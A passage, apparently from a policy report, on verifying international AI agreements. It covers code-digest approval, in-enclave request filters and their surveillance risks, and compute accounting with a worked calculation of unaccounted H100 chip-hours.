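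Approving software by its digest suits a service that changes a few times a year. A research group may edit its code several times a day, and every edit produces a new digest that someone would have to review. If the report covers the program but not the weights, the approved program will run any model the customer loads. With a general model, even a complete report does not show what the system is used for, since the same software can translate both tourist brochures and missile manuals.

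The approved program could also include a filter that checks each request inside protected memory and reports to the operator only how many it refused. The operator would then rely on the filter working well enough, and the customer would rely on it reporting nothing else. O'Gara and colleagues warn that, without rules on who may see such reports and act on them, governments could use the hardware for surveillance or to suppress legitimate work.

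Once inspectors have identified programs, they can also put an upper limit on how much hidden work a data centre could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* calls this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips run, inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 700,000 of them, the other 20,000 allow about 2.4 × 10²² operations at a third of peak speed, or a quarter of 1 per cent of a 10²⁵-operation training run. But 20,000 chip-hours would be more than enough to adapt an existing model to recognise military targets.
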